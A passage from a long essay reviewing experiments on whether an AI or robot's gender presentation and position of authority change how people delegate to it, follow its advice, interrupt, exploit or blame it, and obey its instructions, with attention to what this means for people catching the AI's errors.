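These two findings are compatible. If female voices lost 0.1 standard deviations on half the topics and nothing on the others, their average loss would be 0.05, which is too small to detect even with 4,300 people. The penalty is less certain than the overall result, because splitting the data by type of position gives more chances to find an effect by accident. But it is what one would expect from gender role congruity theory, according to which people react badly to someone who steps outside the role they associate with that person's gender.

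Political persuasion is also an imperfect guide to whether people follow factual advice, because people can look up a fact such as a contract's notice period but usually can't look up the right view on a political topic. If some participants took the agent for a human caller, the penalty may reflect how people respond to women more than how they treat AI.

### Jennifer, Charles and the assistant without a name

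The most detailed evidence on what people do, rather than what they say, comes from a delegation game. *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) analysed the choices of 660 people in a preregistered online experiment with real money at stake.

Only three of the 35 cards in each round had any value. They were worth 10, 24 and 40 tokens, at ten cents per token, and the 10-token card was always face up. Players could search for the best card themselves or have an assistant do it.

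Players who searched for themselves chose their own probability of success, E, and paid 25E² tokens for the effort. A successful search revealed the 40-token card, and a failed one left them with 10. Their expected payoff was therefore 10 + 30E − 25E², which peaks at 19 tokens when E = 0.6. The assistant's search was free, but it always picked the 24-token card when it succeeded and took the 10 when it failed. Delegating therefore earned 10 + 14e tokens on average, where e is the assistant's success rate. This is more than the 19 tokens players could expect from their own best search when e is above 9/14, or about 64%.

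Everyone played ten rounds with a good assistant (e = 0.8) and ten with a poor one (e = 0.6). Delegating paid 21.2 tokens with the good assistant and 18.4 with the poor one, so players should always have delegated to the good one and never to the poor one. The game therefore tested both underreliance and overreliance.

Some players had a virtual assistant and others had a human one, whose results the researchers had recorded in advance. The assistant was called Jennifer or Charles, or had no name. Players saw Jennifer as more female and Charles as more male. The table shows how often players delegated to the assistant.

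| Assistant's name | Virtual, poor | Virtual, good | Human, poor | Human, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 62.4% | 69.6% | 53.9% | 69.4% |
| Charles | 57.7% | 67.7% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| None | 62.5% | 74.1% | 53.2% | 63.0% |

Charles got nearly 8 points more delegation than Jennifer among the poor human assistants, but Jennifer got almost 5 points more than Charles among the poor virtual ones. The result for virtual assistants is the opposite of what status characteristics theory predicts. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to virtual assistants being female.

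That lead is less certain than it looks, though. The reported p-value of 0.018 is about what a test would give if it treated a player's ten choices as if ten different people had made them. Someone who delegates in the first round will probably delegate in the second, so ten rounds from one person provide much less evidence than one round each from ten people. Yang and colleagues also ran regressions that account for repeated choices by the same player, and in the sample as a whole neither name had a significant effect on delegation to virtual assistants.

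In those regressions, naming the poor virtual assistant Jennifer instead of leaving it nameless changed delegation by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, and the confidence interval I calculated from them runs from about −9 to +9. For the good assistant, the estimate was −5, with an interval from about −13 to +3. The regressions don't compare Jennifer with Charles directly, but their estimates imply that people delegated about 4 points more to Jennifer than to Charles when the assistant was poor and 1 point more when it was good. If the uncertainty in that comparison is similar, a 15-point disadvantage for Jennifer looks very unlikely, but a 5-point disadvantage doesn't.

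The averages may also hide a difference between women and men. Compared with no name, women delegated 10.6 points less to the poor virtual assistant when it was called Jennifer and 13.0 points less when it was called Charles. Men delegated 10.0 points more to Jennifer and 3.9 points more to Charles. Of these four estimates, only the 13.0-point drop was statistically significant at the 5% level, so this is thin evidence. But it suggests that a human name put women off, and that the name's gender made little difference to them.

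The game also roughly measured whether players could tell good help from bad. They delegated to the good Jennifer 7 points more often than to the poor one, compared with gaps of 10 points for virtual Charles and 12 for the nameless virtual assistant. The differences between these gaps could easily be chance. All three gaps are far below the 100 points that perfect play would produce, although players had little reason to try harder, because delegating to the poor assistant cost them an average of six cents a round. With all three assistants, overreliance on the poor version was a much bigger problem than any difference between the names.

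### Trusting a voice and following its advice

Research on voice assistants relies more on ratings. In *Gender and task effects of human–machine communication*, for example, Lee, Park and Kim (2024) randomly assigned 172 people to use Siri with a female or male voice, for functional or social tasks, and then measured trust and social presence (the sense of being with someone). Two other studies came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people what they would do.

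In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant that played them product reviews. Each person heard one type of voice: male or female, younger or middle-aged, and positive, neutral or negative in tone. After each review they said how likely they were to buy the product, and at the end they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

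People found the middle-aged male voices more persuasive than the middle-aged female ones, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the younger voices, the estimate was higher for the female ones. Comparing all the male voices with all the female ones would have shown very little difference.

After Pias and colleagues accounted for persuasiveness ratings, the voice's age and gender had no effect on how likely people were to buy. They argue that the voice still mattered indirectly, because some voices were more persuasive and people were more inclined to follow a voice they found persuasive. But participants rated the voice after making all their purchase decisions, so those who liked the products may have rated the voice as more convincing for that reason. Participants also weren't spending any money.

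Health advice has higher stakes. *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (Goodman, 2024) cites an audit of 23 symptom checkers that gave the right advice on where to seek care only 57% of the time. In Goodman's experiment, 77 people aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over listened to four synthetic voices that sounded like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. Each voice diagnosed six medical cases and recommended immediate care, an appointment or self-care for each one. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the recommendation, from 1 to 7.

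Between 91% and 93% of participants correctly identified each voice's gender, so a weak gender cue can't explain the results. The younger male voice had the highest average, at 5.92, followed by the older female voice (5.79), the younger female voice (5.73) and the older male voice (5.66). Voice design had a small but statistically significant effect. But because the male voices had both the highest and lowest scores, the averages for the two genders were nearly identical, at 5.79 for male voices and 5.76 for female ones. The gender gap in trust ratings was also trivial, at about 0.02 on a five-point scale.

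The content of the assistant's advice mattered more than its voice, at least to the older participants. Their average rating was 6.37 when it told them to seek immediate care and 5.59 when it told them to care for themselves at home. This is sensible, because an unnecessary trip to hospital is usually a less serious mistake than staying at home with a dangerous condition.

Goodman's data also show that people's trust in an assistant can differ from their willingness to follow its advice. The correlation between the two was 0.48, so differences in trust accounted for only about 23% of the variation in willingness. Older and younger people trusted the assistants about equally, but older people were clearly more willing to follow their advice (6.07 against 5.40). Young women trusted the older male voice less than the other three voices, but no group's willingness to follow the advice showed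 a significant pattern of this kind.

In their comments, eight people described the older male voice as knowledgeable, more than for any other voice, and nobody said this of the younger female one. This looks like a stereotype, yet people were least willing to follow the older male voice, perhaps because nine of them found it unfriendly. Only 82 of the 150 participants commented on the voices, so these counts are small.

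The two studies conflict on which voices work best. Goodman's "older" man, who sounded about 43 to listeners, came last, whereas middle-aged men were among the most persuasive in the shopping study. The particular voices used may explain the difference. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) used one synthetic voice for each combination of gender and personality, and they acknowledge that differences between conditions could come from accent or speaking style instead. A single female voice may do badly for reasons other than gender, so researchers need to test many female voices to draw conclusions about them in general.

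### A robot that asked for money

An earlier experiment did find that a robot's gender affected behaviour. Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009), in *Persuasive Robotics*, had a humanoid robot give a short talk to visitors at Boston's Museum of Science and then ask them for a donation. The researchers gave each visitor five one-dollar bills, and visitors could keep whatever they didn't donate. Men were more likely to donate when the robot was female, while women showed little preference. People also tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex as more credible, trustworthy and engaging.

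This is a real effect on compliance, but status characteristics theory would have predicted the reverse, since men should be the least willing to go along with a female partner. Men may have liked the female robot more. A talking humanoid robot was also a novelty in 2009, so the effect might be weaker today. Giving a robot two dollars is quite different from accepting its answer, because the visitors weren't judging whether the robot was right, and a donation can't be wrong in the way a notice period can.

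In *He is not more persuasive than her* (2018), Thellman, Hagman and colleagues had a robot give a speech and varied the gender of its voice and appearance. The robot's gender had no effect on how persuasive people found the speech, although women found it more persuasive than men did. This doesn't contradict the museum result, because people's behaviour can change even when their ratings don't. *Gender and Persuasive Messages in Human-Robot Interaction*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, describes the recent literature on robot gender and persuasion as inconclusive.

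Some of the disagreement may come from differences between users. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a service robot's gender mainly affected customers with a low sense of power, who were more open to influence from a "male" robot. People who feel powerful have been found to take less advice from anyone, which could explain why the robot's gender had less effect on them.

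### Labels, tasks and users

The null results come from studies that used different cues. Posard used names and descriptions, the phone experiment used voices, and Thellman and colleagues used a voice and a body together. Users may read a label once and forget it, but they hear a voice in every sentence, so forgotten labels can't explain all the null results. Labels can also affect behaviour. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that they changed how people treated AI partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People may well notice that an AI is "female", and even exploit it for that reason, without thinking its answers are worse.

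The task could matter more than the gender cue. Posard and Yang and colleagues both chose tasks with no obvious link to either gender, which makes the comparison clean but also gives stereotypes the least chance of affecting the results. People might respond differently to a female voice giving advice about car engines. The results of the two most relevant experiments differ somewhat. The sociologists found no effect of AI gender in either of their two types of task, while the phone experiment found a penalty for female voices on some positions. This may be because a shared task gives people a reason to care who is right, whereas in a political argument they can reject the speaker and lose nothing.

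Results on users' own gender are inconsistent. Women responded to names in the delegation game, while men responded to the robot's gender in the museum. In Goodman's experiment, the voice had a small effect on willingness to follow health advice, but that effect didn't differ significantly between younger and older men and women. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. A researcher who tests men and women separately on two outcomes runs four tests, and if no real effects exist, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 19%. Nobody has yet found the same pattern twice in comparable tasks, so there is little reason to give men and women different voices to make them check the answers more carefully.

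## Are female-presenting AIs interrupted, exploited or blamed more?

People can follow an assistant's advice and still treat it badly. A user might talk over an assistant called Ellie and then accept its answer about a notice period. Another might listen politely to an assistant presented as a senior adviser and then ignore its advice. So even if people follow advice from female-presenting AIs as readily as from male-presenting ones, they may interrupt, exploit or blame the female-presenting ones more.

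### Interrupting a shopping assistant

The main evidence on interruptions comes from *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, in which 21 women and 19 men each ordered goods from six shopping lists, using a different assistant for each list. Each assistant had a neutral name, such as Galaxy or Mist, and a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. An experimenter behind a partition played the assistants' recorded lines through a speaker.

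On every list, the assistant got one of the five items wrong by confusing two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". It named the wrong item and asked whether to add it to the cart. When the participant objected, it found the right item and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. The researchers counted an interruption if the participant noticed the error and started talking before the assistant finished its question.

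Men interrupted 19.8% of the errors and women 9.6%. The gender of the voice made no significant difference (p = 0.435), so this experiment does not show that men talk over female voices more than male ones.

The experiment also can't show that people treat all voices alike. Going by the percentages, men interrupted 21 times and women 12 times, across three voices. With so few interruptions, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between two voices.

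The analysis of interruptions also left out nine tasks in which the participant hadn't recognised the error. Eight involved men, which is 7% of the men's tasks, compared with less than 1% of the women's. Two or three inattentive men could account for all eight, so this is weak evidence about men in general. Still, the men interrupted more and also missed more errors, which is a good reason not to treat interruptions as a measure of oversight. Mahmood and Huang had already excluded two other people who failed to identify the error in five of their six tasks and were presumably the worst overseers in the sample.

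### Rude or useful?

Mahmood and Huang suggest that the men's interruptions were impolite and may reflect the authority that men typically hold. Their data fit at least as well with the explanation that men interrupted more in order to correct the assistant. If men were ruder to assistants in general, they should have interrupted more throughout, but they did so only when there was something to correct. Men and women didn't differ significantly in how often they and the assistant talked over each other at other times (p = 0.489).

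In this experiment, though, interrupting saved a second or two at most, because the assistant always stopped to ask for a yes or no, and anyone who had noticed the error could reject the item then. Interruptions matter more when waiting can do harm, for example when an AI agent is already sending an email while it describes what the email says.

To tell disrespect from correction, a researcher would have to compare how often people interrupt an AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Interrupting a female voice only when it is wrong is good oversight, but people who interrupt it equally often when it is right are not listening, and may miss the sentence that contains the mistake.

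The same distinction affects Mahmood and Huang's proposal to use apologies to deter interruptions. Men and assistants talked over each other about half as often when the assistants apologised as when they offered credit (0.17 against 0.34 times per task). Apologies might make conversations smoother, but an assistant that people hesitate to interrupt could be harder to stop when it makes its next mistake. The experiment didn't test this, because each assistant made only one scripted error and apologised after the participant had corrected it.

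### Smiles, laughs and an ambiguous voice

The paper also concludes that men preferred apologetic feminine assistants to apologetic masculine ones. It bases this on counts of gestures and facial expressions on video, not on ratings. Men averaged 1.47 non-verbal reactions when a feminine assistant apologised and 0.61 when a masculine one did. These reactions included frowns as well as smiles and nods.

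One man laughed six times with the apologetic feminine assistant and once with the masculine one, which accounts for about 30% of the gap between the averages. Laughing at an assistant's apology also may not mean preferring that assistant. The men's ratings of the assistants' warmth, competence and handling of the error showed no significant preference for the apologetic feminine one.

The ambiguous voice made less difference than the paper's conclusion suggests. Mahmood and Huang created it by raising the masculine voice by two semitones. Participants rated it 3.93 on average on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), so many of them probably heard a man. They found it less warm than the feminine voice (3.79 against 4.03 out of 5) and more robotic than either the feminine or the masculine voice. The researchers see the lower warmth as a sign that ambiguous voices could weaken the stereotype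 of the warm female assistant. It could also mean that people liked the voice less because it was artificially altered.

The ambiguous voice had no detectable effect on how often people interrupted errors. The feminine voice scored slightly higher than the masculine one on competence (4.00 against 3.83), contrary to the usual stereotype. Those two voices came from different free websites, so recording quality may have mattered as much as gender.

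*Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, who rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The researchers attribute this to unease caused mainly by unfamiliarity, so the effect might shrink as such voices become common. For now, an ambiguous voice may avoid a gender stereotype but provoke a general dislike, and nobody has shown that this dislike makes people better at spotting errors.

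### Exploited or distrusted?

Exploiting an AI is more clearly mistreatment than interrupting it. Bazazi et al. measured exploitation in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, in which 402 participants in the UK played with partners labelled as human or AI. In each game, the participant chose to "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (defect).

In the Bazazi et al. preprint, two cooperators got 70 points each and two defectors got 30 each. If only one player defected, that player got 100 and the other got nothing. A player therefore scored 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner did.

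The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, because a defection alone doesn't show whether the player was greedy or afraid of ending up with nothing. They classed a defection as exploitation if the participant expected cooperation, and as distrust if the participant expected defection. Exploitation accounted for 41.1% of defections against AI partners and 29.9% of those against humans, although people cooperated with both about equally often.

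The next table combines human and AI partners. The first three columns are derived from the percentages in Bazazi et al. and together cover all the games played with each kind of partner. The last column covers only the games in which the participant expected the partner to cooperate.

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Exploited | Distrusted | Exploited, if they expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
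| Female | 59% | 20% | 21% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 49% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 22% | 28% | 34% |
| No gender | 49% | 19% | 32% | 31% |

Participants exploited female-labelled partners nearly twice as often as male-labelled ones, seemingly because they expected female-labelled partners to cooperate more often. Among participants who expected cooperation, the share who took advantage of it was the same for both (last column).

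Participants may not have reported what they really expected, because they entered their choice and their prediction on the same screen. Someone who defected for the extra points could have predicted that their partner would defect too, to make their own choice look less selfish, and may have found that excuse more believable when the partner was male.

The pattern by gender was similar for AI and human partners, with one possible exception. People cooperated less often with female-labelled AI (55.0% of games) than with female-labelled humans (62.2%, p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The researchers also report that people exploited female AI more often than any other kind of partner.

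Bazazi et al. write in their summary that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in their detailed results, distrust was most common towards male humans. People cooperated with male AI about as often as with male humans (40.3% compared with 39.1%).

Participants cooperated with the female-labelled AI more than with any other AI, and 15 percentage points more than with the male-labelled one, so the female label didn't make an AI worse off overall. A company that only wanted people to cooperate with its software would do better with the female label, even though some users would exploit the software.

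An AI's behaviour can also lead people to exploit it, whatever its gender. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with AI partners before each game and knew these partners were machines. They cooperated with fair-acting agents about as much as with humans, but less with agents that cooperated almost every time. If people exploit whoever seems sure to be nice, they would exploit an eager-to-please assistant too.

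The results may not hold everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared players in the United States and Japan, without gender labels. Americans cooperated with 49% of humans and 36% of AI agents, while players in Japan cooperated with 41% of humans and 42% of AI agents.

These results don't measure whether people check an AI's answers, because the partners' moves were random and there was no answer to verify. The game does show that a label can change what people expect of an AI's intentions, but expecting a partner to share points is different from expecting it to read a contract correctly.

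### Blame for a random decision

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the AI was the participant's equal, but Cui and Yasseri (2025) gave it some power over people in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*. They recruited 556 American adults, who tried to identify a robber from pictures, first alone and then by discussing the case online in teams of three. Most teams had a manager labelled as human or AI and as female, male or of unspecified gender. To make an AI's gender plausible, they told participants that its training data came only from groups of that gender.

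The manager would supposedly judge each player's problem-solving and communication, then give the best one an extra £0.50. No manager existed, and the winner was chosen at random. Participants rated managers from 0 to 10 on fairness, trustworthiness and competence, before the task and after the winner was announced. They also rated how willing they would be to work with such a manager.

Before people won or lost, their fairness ratings averaged around 7 and differed little by gender, but the ratings diverged afterwards. The table shows how much lower losers' ratings were than those of winners picked by a male human manager, after adjusting for earlier opinions, demographics and participants' ratings of their own contribution.

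| Manager | Fairness, women | Fairness, men | Trust, women | Trust, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.5 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Male AI | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Unspecified AI | −3.6 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| Female human | −2.2 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Male human | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Unspecified human | −2.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Among women, losing to a female AI lowered the manager's fairness rating by about 2.1 points more than losing to a male AI did. Among men, the difference was about 1.5 points. Judging by the standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain either gap. This is the best evidence so far that people blame female-presenting AIs more.

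Cui and Yasseri also argue that the effects of being female and being an AI compound each other, but the evidence for this is less clear. Among women, the gap between female and male managers was much larger for AI managers (2.1 points) than for human ones (0.6), but among men it was only slightly larger (1.5 against 1.1). With about 27 losers of each gender under each type of manager, both differences could be noise.

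Women also judged the AI of unspecified gender as harshly as the female one, so they seem to have been lenient toward the male AI rather than harsh toward the female one. If so, making an AI manager gender-neutral, as Cui and Yasseri suggest, wouldn't give it the protection from blame that they hope for. Men judged the unspecified AI about midway between the other two.

The blame also depended on how highly losers rated their own contribution compared with their teammates'. For each point of difference, both men and women rated an AI manager about 0.44 points less fair, and women rated a human manager 0.75 points less fair.

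Losers who called the decision unfair were right, because the manager had supposedly judged everyone's performance but the choice was random. For oversight, people's leniency toward the male AI may be more worrying than the harsh ratings, since its decision was just as baseless. If a male persona makes an arbitrary decision seem reasonable, fewer people may ask for an explanation. However, the experiment gave nobody a way to question or appeal the decision, so it shows only what people thought of their managers, not whether they would obey an AI manager.

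### Robots that refuse

People may also react differently to a female-presenting machine when it refuses a request. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, showed people online videos of a robot called Bob or Alice teaching two humans to play Battleship. When one player left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot for something improper. The minor request was for a hint about how to win, and the serious one was to check whether the absent player's wallet had any money in it. The robot refused, more bluntly in some videos than in others.

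The researchers based the experiment on politeness theory, in which "face" is the public image people want to protect. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the requester's face because it implies that they wanted something wrong. Earlier work had found that people like a robot best when the force of its refusal matches the seriousness of the request. That work used a robot called Pepper, which the researchers considered implicitly feminine. They therefore wanted to know whether a robot's gender changes how harsh a refusal people will accept.

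The researchers predicted that viewers would think less of a female-presenting robot that refused a request, because people associate women with being supportive and cooperative. The results suggested this was right, though the researchers describe the pattern as complicated and word it cautiously. They also expected viewers to react worse to refusals when the requester was a man, but viewers seemed to find refusing a man more acceptable than refusing a woman. Viewers also seemed to prefer robots whose gender matched their own or the requester's.

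These opinions came from people who watched someone else being refused. A person whose own order was rejected might take it worse, or might later be grateful. We also can't tell from the videos whether people would overrule Alice more often than Bob. That would matter for safety if the refusal were justified, because a user who resents it may look for a way around it.

When people abuse a robot, meek replies like Siri's may do practical as well as social harm. In ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022), a researcher argues that robots need some social credibility to motivate people, for example to keep up healthy habits, and hopes that a feminist approach to robot design can serve that goal as well as inclusion. A robot that answers back might annoy people but still earn more respect and credibility, so an experiment that measured only how much people liked it would miss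 that gain.

### A female voice on the team

A female presentation may be an advantage for some users, although so far it has mostly looked like a liability for the AI. Hwang and Won (2024), in *The Sound of Support*, put 178 people into 60 online teams of three, each with either two men and one woman or two women and one man. A voice agent joined them, appearing on screen only as an abstract moving shape.

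Each team did two tasks, one with a female-sounding agent and one with a male-sounding one, in random order. In one task they had 10 minutes to think of ways to save water or energy. In the other they had 15 minutes to decide which of five employees to promote. After every three turns by the humans, the agent added an idea or argument from a script the researchers had written with ChatGPT, so the content was the same in both voices.

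Women who were alone among men talked more and contributed more ideas when the agent sounded female. Men who were alone among women also talked more when the agent sounded male, but they were less focused on the task. The agent's voice helped less when participants had experienced severe marginalisation. Hwang and Won think a same-gender agent works somewhat like a same-gender colleague, whose presence makes a person feel less of an outsider.

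The finding about ideas comes from a small sample. Each team did the idea task only once, so of the 30 women in male-majority teams, about 15 heard the female agent and about 15 heard the male one. A few unusually talkative women in the first group could noticeably change the average.

It's also unclear how the extra talk would affect oversight. A woman who stays silent among male colleagues won't tell them the AI has made a mistake, so a voice that gets her talking could help the whole team catch errors. Or she might feel allied with the agent and be slower to contradict it. The promotion task had no right answers, and the researchers measured talking time, ideas and agreement, not whether anyone corrected the agent. They could test this by repeating the experiment with the same teams, adding a few false statements to the agent's script, and counting how many each team catches with each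 voice.

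## Do people obey an AI or robot placed in authority over them?

The AI managers in Cui and Yasseri's experiment supposedly chose who got a bonus, but they gave no orders that people could refuse. Researchers who study obedience to machines have mostly put a robot in charge of a task and tested whether people followed its instructions.

### Renaming files for a robot

In 2013 Derek Cormier, James Young and colleagues at the University of Manitoba tested whether people would carry on with a boring job because a robot told them to. They modelled the experiment on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter pressed people to give someone else what they thought were electric shocks. Young and Cormier describe their much milder version in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?*

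Participants changed file names from .jpg to .png on a computer, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. The experimenter was a robot for half of the people and a human for the rest. The robot was a Nao, a humanoid that stands 58 centimetres tall and spoke like a child, and the human was a male actor, aged 27, who wore a lab coat.

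Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." People who kept refusing could leave. For anyone who gave in but later tried to stop again, the prods restarted from the first.

With the human in charge, 86% of participants kept going until the 80-minute mark. With the robot, 46% did.

Many people argued with the robot, pointing out that they were free to leave or proposing a compromise, and then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, but they had continued anyway. According to Vice's *a robot made me do it*, people also complained more crudely to the robot than to the human, sometimes swearing. The way people spoke to the robot made its authority seem weaker than it was.

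The 46% isn't purely a measure of obedience to a robot, though. Nobody did the task without an experimenter, so we don't know how many people would have stayed for 80 minutes anyway. The robot was also speaking for the university, and some participants realised that a person in another room was controlling its speech and gestures. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues took on the harder task of designing a robot that people obey without attributing its authority to a person or organisation.

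The 40-point gap is also not a clean comparison of humans with machines, because the human was a grown man in a lab coat and the robot was the size of a toy. Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland (2025) found a much smaller gap with a different robot, the humanoid Pepper. They also had people change file extensions, supervised by either a human or the robot. The supervisor encouraged anyone who seemed reluctant, such as a participant who paused for more than ten seconds. The researchers reported 63% obedience to the robot and 75% to the human.

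The people under the robot also got less done. They renamed 224 files, compared with 355 under the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file rather than 23. Working at less than a third of the speed should have cut the number of files by much more than 37%. A few very slow people probably raised the average time, so the number of files is the better guide to how most people behaved. Some of the gap in files may come from people who gave up early. But people can also stay in the chair and put in less effort, and the obedience rates wouldn't measure this.

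In both experiments, people had to decide whether to continue a tedious task, not whether the robot was right. Someone who renames files for 80 minutes because a robot tells them to might still object if the same robot misread a contract's notice period.

### A robot boss and a robot helper

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto (2021) tested the same robot, Pepper, in two roles. Thirty-two people did memory tasks and puzzles with it, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* For half, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them in, asked them to sit down and ran the session with no human in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

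The Pepper robot was less persuasive when it was in charge than when it was a helper, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On their measure of how much Pepper influenced the final answers, the helper scored about 60% with both men and women. The robot in charge scored about 45% with women and 25% with men.

Saunderson suggests that men may have felt threatened by a robot in authority, though he calls this speculative. Each group had only 16 people, perhaps eight men and eight women, so the difference between men and women may be due to chance.

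The overall result has another weakness, because more than Pepper's rank changed. Most people who found a robot alone in the room looked uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes, but a human introduced the helper and ran the session. People may be more open to a robot's suggestions when a human seems to vouch for it.

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, found that power increased a robot's influence. Each participant worked in a team with one human and one robot. According to the literature summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), whichever of the two had authority influenced participants significantly more.

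When Hou, Lee and Jung write in their paper's subtitle that robots in power can have more influence than humans, they mean humans without power. This doesn't imply that people would rather obey a robot boss than a human one, and in both file-renaming experiments people obeyed the human more.

So the Manitoba and Polish results don't contradict Hou, Lee and Jung's, but the Toronto result seems to. Putting a robot in charge lowered its influence in Toronto and raised it in the team experiment.

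### What put the robot in charge

These researchers gave their robots different kinds of authority. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review by Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), distinguishes power, often defined as control over things that others value, from authority, which is power that people accept as legitimate. It also uses a list of five sources of power by the psychologists French and Raven: rewards, coercion, a legitimate position, expertise, and other people's wish to identify with the person who has the power.

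| Experiment | What the robot was in charge of | Comparison | More obeyed or influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | The session, including whether to urge people on | A human in the same role | The human |
| Poland | The session, including whether to urge people on | A human in the same role | The human, by a smaller margin |
| Toronto | The session, with no human present | The same robot as a human's helper | The helper |
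| Mixed team | A team with a human and the participant | A human teammate | Whichever had authority |

Holding the formal position of boss seems to have made the robot Pepper less persuasive than it was as a helper in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. Every participant did the tasks twice. Pepper offered money for correct answers the first time and threatened financial penalties for wrong ones the second time. It did this in both roles, so the boss and the helper had the same power to reward and punish, and control over money can't explain the result.

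A robot may have particular difficulty punishing people. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with a robot's punishments and may not have accepted its right to punish them.

Whether people see a robot as part of their group can also affect whether they obey it. In an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues, which Hou, Cheon and Jung describe, people usually followed a human's instructions over a robot's. They followed the robot when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority. That could help explain the team experiment, in which the robot was a teammate as well as a leader, whereas the Toronto robot led the session but was a stranger to the participants.

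A bossy manner often brings no influence. Hou, Cheon and Jung cite a study in which people watched videos of dominant and submissive robots and found the dominant ones less trustworthy. Physical size may not help either. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robot entered the room after the experiment had supposedly ended, with a tablet that invited people to answer a 300-question questionnaire. People complied more with a short robot than with a tall one. A company that wants people to obey its software might therefore gain nothing by making it sound bossy, although the robot in the height study was asking for a favour, not exercising authority.

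### Does legitimacy explain the conflict?

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, argue that a robot's power increases compliance only if people accept that power as legitimate. This would explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Saunderson had suggested something similar about Pepper, which he thought shared neither an identity nor a history with the participants. Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, also propose legitimacy as a reason employees might follow an AI manager.

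Cao and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 431 people in total. In the first two, they gave power to either a robot or a human, and gave participants a reason to accept the leader's position, a reason to reject it or no explanation. The reasons concerned competence and whether the procedure had been fair. Participants complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate than when it didn't.

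The third experiment was more like ordinary collaboration, and the researchers left people to form their own views of the leader. People saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one and complied with it less. The lower perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the lower compliance.

The first two experiments are stronger evidence than the third because the researchers controlled the reasons for accepting the leader. In the third, people may have disliked a robot's decisions for some other reason and then rated both its legitimacy and its suggestions lower. All three used online tasks with a simulated robot and decisions about allocating something under uncertainty. The leader's power consisted of a role and control over the final decision and bonuses.

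Legitimacy broadly fits the older Polish and Manitoba findings, since people may well see a human experimenter as having more right to give orders than a robot. But Vice reports that 76% of people in the Manitoba experiment considered the robot a legitimate authority, while only 46% stayed to the end. At least 30% of participants must therefore have accepted its authority and stopped early anyway. Legitimacy may make people more likely to obey, but it clearly wasn't enough to keep all of them obeying in that experiment.

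The legitimacy explanation also fits the Toronto result, but Saunderson arrived at it by searching the literature after seeing the data. It is an after-the-fact explanation of the team experiment too. People may have accepted the robot's leadership there because they saw it as legitimate, but the argument is circular if the evidence for legitimacy is that they went along with the robot. A fair test would repeat both experiments, ask people beforehand how legitimate they find the robot's position, and see whether their answers predict which robot they follow. Until someone does this, I would treat legitimacy as the best available explanation, but not an established one.

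The two sources of legitimacy that Cao and colleagues used, competence and fair procedure, have different implications for oversight. If a robot has its position because it is competent, it makes sense to follow it more often. A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept that the robot is in charge, but no reason to think its next answer is correct. An employer could use a completely fair process and still choose an AI supervisor that misreads contracts. If fairness makes staff comply more with the supervisor's right and wrong instructions alike, they will accept more of its errors.

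The same problem could arise with security robots. Xin Ye and Lionel Robert found that people trust robots in positions of authority more when the robots give clear explanations and enforce rules consistently (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters*, 2026). Clear explanations can help people spot a mistake, but a robot can also enforce a mistaken rule consistently.

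### A mushroom instead of a sausage

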